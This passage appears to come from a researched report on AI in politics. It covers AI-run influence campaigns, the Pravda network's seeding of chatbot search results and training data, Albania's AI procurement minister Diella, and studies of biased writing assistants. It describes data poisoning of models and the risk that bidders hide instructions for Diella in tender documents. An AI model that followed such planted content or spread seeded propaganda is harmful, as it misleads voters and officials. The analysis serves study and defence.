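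Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, also found limits. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results, the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps of a simulated campaign and could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself. The version with full safety training refused the task from the start. Developers have since released stronger models, so these limits in ability may not last.

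Complete campaigns have run only in simulation. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network with as many as 100,000 AI agents, some acting as citizens and others as covert operators. They compared 13 pairs of runs, with and without the operators. The operators raised citizens' trust in Russia by 0.130 and their support for eating insects by 0.132, and in a separate experiment they lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336, all on the simulator's scale. But the researchers set the rule for how much a post could change a simulated citizen's mind, and they say the experiment does not estimate persuasion in the real world. It does show that software can carry a campaign through from planning to adaptation.

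### What developers can see

The lack of known swarms is only moderately reassuring, because developers see a limited part of the problem. Anthropic can often see operators plan a campaign and write its material, but it cannot see what happens after the campaign goes live. When developers catch campaigns early, the cases they publish are also more likely to show small audiences. Operators who run open-weight models on private computers never appear in developers' reports. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models.

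Developers also choose which cases to publish, and they benefit from showing that their safeguards work. Operators' figures are no more reliable. A Turkish company sold an election-manipulation platform for use in Malaysia. Its dashboards showed millions of views for one politician's account, but the product included artificial views, and Anthropic could not verify the numbers.

Outside evidence fills some of these gaps. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that exposed the Central African operation, and independently confirmed who was involved. Outside researchers can also ask readers whether they believe the material, which a developer's usage records cannot show. The Twitter study of 2016 went further and compared exposure with people's opinions and turnout. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of an AI-run campaign.

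### The Pravda network

A fake persona has to get people's attention, but a planted web page can reach an audience through a chatbot as long as the chatbot's search tool finds it. The best-known attempt to do this is the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that seem to publish for AI models rather than for people. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counted about 150 sites in the network and reported that their articles come from other sources, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

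Measurements of how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda differ widely.

| Test | Source of the claims | Answers that repeated or supported them |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network | 33% |
| Manchester and Bern researchers, April 2025 | Pravda network | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Foundation to Battle Injustice | 16.6% |

The highest figure comes from *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), for which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less repetition. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers supported a false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 34, but only four of those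 used the site to back up the claim.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as repetition. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted answers as repetition even when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for not publishing the full set. The two tests also covered different chatbots, and companies may have blocked some Pravda sites in the weeks between them.

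The choice of questions affects how often Pravda citations appear. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned false claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Each question produced 32 answers. Pravda citations appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions (9%), 20 of the 160 answers to the other obscure questions (12.5%) and none of the 96 answers about well-known claims. A test using only obscure questions would make the problem look worse, while one using only well-known false claims might miss it.

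Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is mostly data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little, rather than successful manipulation. Their evidence is stronger for data voids than against manipulation. Publishing on a subject nobody else covers is an obvious way to plant a claim, and they acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Lawfare argues that some chatbot failures are accidental and others come from deliberate seeding. The Alyukov study was also small, with all questions asked in English on a single day.

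The think tank Demos tested a different source, a fake human rights organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner Group, founded in 2021. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that Demos put 50 claims from the organisation's articles to five models in three languages. About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the EU had sanctioned the source. OpenAI objected that the test used a retired model available only to developers, not ChatGPT. This limits what the result shows about ordinary users, though businesses also build products on such models.

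None of these percentages measures how often people encounter Russian propaganda in everyday use. That depends on how often they ask about such obscure claims, and they probably rarely do.

### Propaganda in training text

A company can block a bad website from its chatbot's searches, but removing what a model learned in training is much harder. Many developers train models on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl adds roughly 2 billion pages a month, so 40,000 articles would be about 0.002% of a single month's collection. But even a small number could matter on a subject that few other pages cover.

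A page can be in the archive without a model having learned from it. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model completed it almost word for word. But the same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, perhaps because Meta had filtered them out. Most Pravda articles are too recent to test with this model. DFRLab's prediction that the network will "almost certainly" skew future models is therefore stronger than its evidence, especially since some developers, such as TildeOpen's, remove the network's sites before training.

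### Candidates who write for chatbots

American politicians have adopted a more open version of the same approach. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him. He published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, and the chatbots later connected his personal history to his policies, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal group that helps new candidates, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over these answers. Haines has an interest in making this claim because he leads a team that built a tool for influencing the answers, but Lloyd's experience makes it plausible for candidates with little other coverage.

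Better-known candidates have to compete with many news stories. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* compared two rivals for the Senate in Georgia and found that chatbots returned repeatedly to Jon Ossoff's detailed, clearly labelled issue pages. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study from an AI-marketing company. The study nonetheless found that Republicans had the advantage on the economy, because they repeated a more consistent message across their websites, official records and media coverage.

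Campaigns can use the same methods against opponents. NOTUS reported that American Bridge, a liberal group, now publishes its research on Republican candidates' weaknesses in a form that chatbots can easily find. The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION CAMPAIGNS* reports that Reuters saw a proposal to create hundreds of pieces of policy material for Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts.

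When a chatbot draws on a candidate's website, it may restate the campaign's wording in its own neutral voice, and a reader who doesn't check the citation may take it for an independent summary. The same can happen when chatbots cite Grokipedia. A candidate's website is not a covert source, though, and voters benefit when a chatbot describes policies correctly.

An outsider can have even more success than a candidate. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, an election site designed to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude and an army* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. These figures don't measure whether the site changed the chatbots' answers or anyone's vote. Claude at first relied on established non-profit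 voter guides, but by the Post's second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too. A developer that checked its chatbot's sources only once, early in the campaign, would have missed the change.

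## Albania's AI minister and AI in law-making

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system as the minister in charge of public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for state contracts. The system is called Diella, after the Albanian word for sun. Rama promised that it would decide all public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption*.

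Fourteen months later, Rama said that people would still make the decisions. Work was only about to start on the procurement software that Diella would use.

### A chatbot with a minister's title

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). OpenAI's language models run on Microsoft's cloud, and AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide the replies. A later version added a voice and an animated woman in traditional dress. The actress Anila Bisha has sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice without permission. The government denies this.

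In January 2026 Diella was still helping people apply for services online and was expected to start assessing bids soon, according to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times article. Diella does not appear to have scored a bid, excluded a company or awarded a contract since then. So far it has helped citizens find documents that e-Albania's older systems produce.

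Diella's legal standing is also modest. The president's decree approving Rama's 16-member cabinet did not list Diella, DW reported. Article 2 instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", which DW describes as control over an entity with no legal existence. AI World notes that the constitution's rules on appointing ministers don't mention the possibility of an AI. When the government played a speech by Diella in parliament, the speech counted against Rama's speaking time. Koha's *Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes him explaining that the decree had placed the system under him. The opposition Democratic Party said it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*.

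On paper, then, there is no doubt about who answers for Diella. It is the prime minister.

### One tender, step by step

Rama gave a fuller account of the plan in a speech on 17 November 2026, which the government's Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Technical specifications, price ceilings and the review and scoring of bids would be "under Diella's supervision". The table applies the plan to a ministry buying 1,000 laptops. The government has not published a design, so the last column is an inference from how tenders and language models work.

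| Step | Diella's planned part | Advises or decides | Who could change the result unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria: officials describe the laptop and set a maximum price | Supervises both | Advises | An official who describes one company's model; whoever writes Diella's instructions |
| Exclusion: officials reject companies that don't qualify | Collects each company's records from more than 40 public registers | Advises, but would decide in effect if a missing record meant automatic rejection | Anyone who can edit a register |
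| Scoring: bids get points for price and quality | Supervises the review and scoring | Advises, but would decide in effect if officials always accepted its scores | Whoever sets the weights, edits the instructions or changes the model |
| Award: an official signs the contract | None stated | A person decides | The official, or anyone with a hold over them |
| Appeal: a losing company complains | None stated | A person decides | Anyone who can frighten the company into withdrawing |

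A small example shows how much depends on the setup. Company A's bid gets 100 points for price and 70 for quality. Company B's gets 90 for both. If price counts for 60% and quality for 40%, B wins:

A: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88

B: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 90 = 90

If price counts for 80%, A wins by 94 to 90, even though no bid has changed and the software has made no mistake. Publishing the weights before the bids come in prevents anyone from adjusting the weights afterwards, but the quality score is harder to protect. With the original weights, cutting B's quality score from 90 to 84 would give A the contract, and rewording a sentence in the system prompt could plausibly lower the score that much.

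Rama said in Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* that losing bidders will be able to go through the process by hand, page by page, and that a person will again make the decision. A manual check would catch a wrong entry in a register, but it would not explain why a model gave 84 points instead of 90 unless the bidder could also see the exact instructions and rerun the same version of the model.

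It is unclear when any of this will start. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, which announced help from the United Nations' procurement office, reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had set the autumn of the following year as the target for AI in procurement. In October 2026, however, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported her as saying that it would begin that autumn. Rama's speech the next month makes the later date more believable. He also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to handle some procurement work alongside Diella.

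### The inquiry into Diella's makers

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) announced that AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were under house arrest. SPAK has investigated 19 of the agency's tenders, worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that a criminal group chose the winners in advance, inflated the value of tenders, and used threats and violence to make rivals drop their complaints. Some of AKSHI's contracts were state secrets, which would have made rigging harder to notice.

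IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Prosecutors suspect that kidnappers threatened a technology entrepreneur with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen tenders, and that officials took kickbacks, some as cash hidden in wine boxes. None of the accused had been indicted by mid-August. The High Court later replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a duty to report twice a month and a ban on leaving the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. She was still reporting on 17 November, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). Rama presented his new procurement model the same day.

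The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, so the inquiry is not evidence that anyone has tampered with it. But AKSHI holds most of the important means of controlling an AI official. It writes the instructions, connects the data and runs the platform, and Tirana Times describes it as an office under the prime minister's authority. If the allegations are true, the people with those powers were selling contracts while they built a system meant to prevent that.

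The January *New York Times* article, reprinted by Alfapress, raises the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption. Dr Hoxhaj, an academic quoted in the article, replied that "only time will tell" and pointed out that the government had not interfered in the inquiry. The government deserves credit for that, but its restraint supports the case for independent prosecutors more than the case for Diella.

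An AI that scored bids would not have stopped much of what SPAK describes. If a group has frightened off the other companies, even an impartial scorer will pick the one that remains. By Rama's own figures, 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 attracted a single bid, which leaves a scorer nothing to compare, though the EU figure was higher, at 32.3%. Risk analysis, which is also part of his plan, looks more promising. Software could compare thousands of tenders and flag inflated price ceilings, or companies that repeatedly withdraw their complaints, for investigators to follow up.

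### Drafting laws and reading consultations

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a part in writing laws rather than applying them. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose AI system is meant to link federal and local laws with court rulings and data from public services, track the laws' effects, and suggest amendments. The government expected the system to make law-making 70% faster, but that figure doesn't measure whether the laws would be better.

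The system only makes suggestions, and people still approve each law, but those suggestions will depend on which effects somebody tells it to measure. If it tracks how quickly courts settle rent disputes, but not how many tenants lose their homes, it will tend to recommend rules that settle disputes quickly. In most democracies an elected parliament might notice the omission, but the Emirates' federal assembly is largely advisory and only half elected, so fewer people are in a position to object.

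Britain has tried AI on a more limited task, sorting the written answers that people send to public consultations. The government built a tool called Consult, which proposes themes and assigns each answer to them, and officials check the result. Its first live test, in 2025, was on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. According to the UK government, the themes were nearly identical to those that officials found by hand, and the differences had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked.

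That is an encouraging result for a dull and expensive job, although the government was evaluating its own tool. It also measures only one kind of accuracy, and officials do not hold consultations just to count opinions. One nurse who explains why a proposed rule would be unsafe may deserve more attention than 500 people who simply dislike it, yet an almost perfect ranking of themes could omit her point. Counting by theme would also favor anyone who can send comments in bulk, as the campaign over Californian gas heaters did.

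### Do officials defer to AI advice?

All three governments say that a person will make the final decision. How much protection that gives depends on how often the person disagrees with the software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments on this in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert.

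In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. In the second, participants were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not do this, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results in that case, so officials elsewhere may be less wary.

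These results are evidence against the idea that officials trust a machine just because it is a machine, but they are less reassuring about Diella. An official who would normally accept an expert's score could accept an AI's score just as readily, and the AI's advice would then in effect be the decision. The experiments also used a bare prediction, whereas a language model can attach a page of fluent reasons to its score. Officials may also have to explain why they overruled the AI, but will rarely have to explain why they agreed with it.

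### For and against an AI official

Rama defends Diella mainly as a way to prevent bribery and favouritism. "We are a country of cousins", he said, according to Koha, and fairness is hard in such a country. Software has no relatives and no use for a bribe, but the people who write its instructions may have both. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, warns that the system makes corruption possible on a new scale. An official who takes bribes can rig the tenders she handles, but someone who can edit instructions shared by every ministry could rig every ministry's tenders.

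There is little evidence yet that Diella has reduced corruption. Koha reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. They wrote in December 2025, when Diella was not yet assessing bids, so this can't be a measured effect of its decisions. Rama's figures actually suggest that older methods can work. He said that negotiated procedures with no competition fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year, before any AI was involved. (That is a share of procedures, which may differ from the share of money, and a tender with a secretly chosen winner would still count as competitive.)

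Speed is a stronger argument. Companies now spend time and staff collecting certificates for each bid, and Rama says Diella would open all of a company's records with one click. Small firms would probably gain most. But connecting 40 registers is ordinary database work, and the government could do it without involving a language model in scoring bids.

Supporters can also argue that software can apply the same standard to the first bid and the three-hundredth. But language models may score the same document differently if someone rephrases it. Bidders would learn to write for the model, as American candidates now do for chatbots, and some might hide instructions to it in their documents. Testing the system on old tenders with known problems would show how serious these weaknesses are.

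The most common objection is that nobody can hold a machine to account. Albania's decree formally makes Rama responsible, and a named official will sign each award. But a prime minister can't review thousands of contracts for laptops and road repairs, and the official can say that she followed the system. Requiring officials to record their own scores before they see the AI's would make that excuse harder to use, but it would also lose much of the time saved.

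Hidden criteria are easier to deal with, because the government could publish Diella's instructions, as xAI did with many of Grok's. The government has also said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. The auditors would need to come from outside AKSHI and the prime minister's office, and they would need the logs to check that Diella was using the published instructions.

The remaining worry is that Albania depends on a foreign supplier. OpenAI could retire or retrain the model in the middle of a tender, so two identical bids scored a week apart could get different results. Albania could insist on a fixed version for each tender, or run an open-weight model on its own servers. Running its own model would end its dependence on OpenAI and Microsoft, but AKSHI would then control the model as well as the instructions.

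## Writing assistants and their effect on opinions, style and speech

In experiments, writing assistants have changed what people write and, to a smaller extent, what they think. They are assistive tools, since their words are used only if the user accepts them, and she can delete them afterwards. But someone who presses the tab key to accept the end of a sentence may not think of it as advice, whereas an official who received a score from Diella would at least know that an AI was advising her.

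### Biased autocomplete

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave the first demonstration on a public issue in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

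Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side it favoured. On average they wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model, so they had not simply let it write for them. Haste explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opinions in the posts moved by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

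In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, an effect of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved people by 0.19 standard deviations the other way. Few users noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who probably disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

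Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published a larger follow-up in March 2026. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in education, some with GPT-3.5 suggesting phrases in favour of the tests. The opinions of those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale. This is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, since the ends of the five-point scale are four points apart. The average persuasive conversation in the large UK experiments moved opinion by 9.4 points, though the issues and participants differed.

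The second experiment, with 1,097 people, recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with GPT-4 leaning left or right depending on the topic. Again their opinions moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not.

Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. By contrast, Orchinik and Rand found that a warning roughly halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot. One possible reason for the difference is that people who argue with a chatbot are already judging its claims, whereas people who write with autocomplete are concentrating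 on their own essay. However, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings also failed to reduce the influence of a chatbot instructed to take the user's side in a personal matter.

Mor Naaman of Cornell University, a co-author of both studies, told Science News that flipping an election would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. Writing assistants might sway that many voters, but the experiments are weak evidence that they would. They measured only short-term effects and required every participant to write about the issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the hidden campaign achieved little partly because its subject rarely came up. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text and gender stereotypes, adds that paid participants have less reason than ordinary users to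 make sure a suggestion says what they mean, so experiments may overstate the influence of longer suggestions.

### Why suggestions change the writer's mind

Psychologists found long ago that people tend to adopt opinions they have expressed. Williams-Ceci gives three possible explanations. People may change their opinion to relieve the discomfort of having written something they don't believe. They may infer what they think from what they wrote. Or the arguments they have just used may come to mind more easily when someone asks for their view. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

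Two results complicate the explanation. In the first experiment, a third group read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without help. Their opinions moved less, so it seems to matter that the suggestions appear during the writing. Dolan also reports that opinions moved among the about 30% of people with autocomplete who accepted no suggested words, so copying the AI's sentences can't explain their change.

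Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing session, while replaying it on screen, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they wanted to say. The writers then judged the suggestion and built on it instead of continuing to look for their own ideas. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. In the logs, people who saw a suggestion on a topic were much more likely to cover it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that was accepted directly.

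A person can therefore reject the AI's words but keep its idea, and then be persuaded by her own version of it. The logs don't prove this, since the model based each suggestion on what the person had already typed and may sometimes have predicted what she was about to write anyway. But the interviews and the weaker effect of the list are both consistent with it.

### How to measure similarity

Suggestions can also make different people's writing more alike, even when the suggestions favour no political side. To measure this, researchers use an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning or style get similar lists. They then compare two texts by their cosine similarity:

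similarity of A and B = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely have a clear meaning individually. Suppose that three people write about biryani and that each text's vector has just two numbers, one for general praise ("rich", "aromatic") and one for specific detail, such as regional recipes. Text A is all praise, (1, 0). Text B has some of each, (0.8, 0.6). Text C is all detail, (0, 1). Each vector has a length of 1, so the similarity of A and B is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Suppose the writer of C then accepts some suggestions and her text's vector becomes (0.6, 0.8).

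| Pair | C written alone | C written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Only one person used the AI, but the group's average similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Similarity is not a measure of quality, so C may also be better than before.

Some researchers instead compare each text with the average of all the others. In the first column, A's average similarity to B and C is 0.40, but its similarity to the average of their vectors is 0.45. Scores from studies that use different methods or embedding models therefore aren't directly comparable.

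### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Some received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, with the same instructions in both countries. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 when neither used AI and 0.54 when both did, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations.

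Using AI brought Indians' writing 0.22 SD closer to that of Americans who wrote alone, but brought Americans' writing only 0.12 SD closer to that of Indians who wrote alone. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to tell which country a text came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% when the writers had used AI, and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails alone, which contained few obvious clues such as the names of dishes. The AI reduced grammatical errors by about the same amount in both groups, so better grammar does not explain the convergence.

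Without AI, Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi. With AI, they wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and warmth. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Three of the essays Indians wrote with AI named sushi as the favourite food, compared with none of those they wrote without it. Indians also accepted more suggestions and had to change them more often. They still finished 35% faster than Indians without AI, which may explain why they accepted the suggestions.

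The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison of 0.48 with 0.54 rests on 6,960 pairs of texts written by only 118 people, so one unusual writer affects dozens of pairs. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, point out that a standard test understates the uncertainty in such data. They used a method that accounts for the overlap between pairs and still found that AI made texts more alike. This makes the basic result more believable, but they did not compare cultures.

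### Stories and essays

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, others for up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which included the story's chance of becoming a publishable book. Writers who had scored lowest on an earlier word test of creativity gained most, while those who had scored highest gained little or nothing.

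The stories in both AI groups were also more similar to one another than the stories written alone. The increase was less than one point on a scale from 0 to 100, but that was roughly a tenth of the range for stories written alone, whose scores spanned only about eight points. Readers who saw six stories each would hardly have noticed, because a loss of variety shows only across the whole collection.

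Researchers disagree about whether AI changes what people say or only how they say it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which the style became more uniform but the core content stayed the same. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that the content changes too. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021. The students' own revisions had been small and had moved the essays in different directions. All three models moved the essays much further and in the same direction, towards a style and content that none of the students' essays had.

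In one case, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their perks did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the student's reason but left the conclusion nearly the same. However, the models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, some of it about content, which may have influenced their edits.

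Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on AI were nearly 70% more likely to write a neutral essay. But participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. The team also studied peer reviews, the assessments scientists use to decide what gets published, at a major machine-learning conference where AI had generated or heavily edited an estimated 21% of them. Scores in those reviews were a point higher on average, and the reviews put less weight on clarity and significance. Reviewers who used AI may also have differed from those who didn't, but if AI caused the difference in the reviews, it is already changing what a scientific field rewards.

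### When variety survives

In newer experiments, AI again reduced variety, but how much depended on how people used it. Jo and Raghavan had 200 people write short stories and 400 write camera advertisements, half of them with GPT-5 mini. Most of those with AI asked for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were very similar. Many of the stories opened with a character waking up. People then edited the drafts heavily. The first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the final versions. Even so, the final versions were significantly more alike than texts written without AI in 19 of 28 comparisons.

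The researchers also promised some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for quality. The originality bonus made camera advertisements written with AI more varied on six of seven measures, though still less varied than those people wrote alone. For stories, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. People who kept little of the AI's wording wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI. More experienced AI users tended to keep more of the AI's wording. If this is a habit that develops with use, people's writing could become still more alike as they get used to these tools.

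A writing assistant's effect on variety also depends on whether the writer or the AI comes up with the ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors with different kinds of help. Variety fell when the AI supplied the ideas, but writers with different native languages kept their advantage in variety if they came up with the ideas themselves and used the AI afterwards.

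Could AI ever add variety? Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, use a formula that shows how. Let x be the share of people who use AI, and pick two people at random. The chance that both work alone is (1 − x)², the chance that both use AI is x², and the chance that only one does is 2x(1 − x). The average difference between two people's texts is therefore:

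variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Suppose, using invented values, that two texts written alone differ by 0.60 on average, two written with AI by 0.20, and one of each by 0.70. Variety is the average difference across all pairs of texts, so it is 0.60 when nobody uses AI. It rises to 0.61 when 10% of writers use AI, because a text written with AI differs more from one written alone than two written alone differ from each other. It falls to 0.55 when half of writers use AI and to 0.20 when all of them do. The first users of a new tool can therefore make a culture slightly more varied before wider use makes it less varied.

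In experiments on short stories and scientific hypotheses, Nguyen and colleagues found that variety generally fell as more people used AI, most steeply when people copied its answers. Allowing more back-and-forth and using a mix of models and personas reduced the loss.

Variety increases most clearly in vocabulary. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indians who used AI repeated fewer words within each text, though this also brought their word use closer to the Americans'. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar split in models, where training to follow instructions widened the range of words but narrowed the range of sentence structures and meanings. A text can therefore seem richer on its own while adding less to what others have written.

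### Chatbot words in podcasts

A word like "delve" in an essay may have come straight from ChatGPT, but people who use it in unplanned conversation have probably adopted it into their own vocabulary. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words typical of AI, such as "significant", were becoming more common in both papers and talks at machine-learning conferences. But academics often read their talks from notes, which an AI may have helped write.

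The best evidence comes from a podcast study by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended with recordings up to April 2026. They transcribed 824,634 episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous. To find the words ChatGPT favours, they had GPT models polish human-written texts and counted which words became more common.

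Words also come into fashion by themselves, so for each word the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mixture's use matched the word's use before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mixture's use after the release estimates how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT. They left out close synonyms because ChatGPT might have affected those too.

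Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than its synthetic control predicted (interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers found no such change when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on one of 28 earlier dates. Some words become more common because people are discussing a new subject, as with "vaccine" in 2020, but "meticulous" and "boast" have no obvious connection with AI.

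The rise seen in science and technology podcasts is therefore unlikely to be an ordinary fashion. The evidence elsewhere is weaker, as "delve" rose by about 9% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects and fell slightly in sports podcasts. The method also can't show whether a speaker learned a word from a chatbot, from an article a chatbot wrote or from a colleague who had picked it up first.

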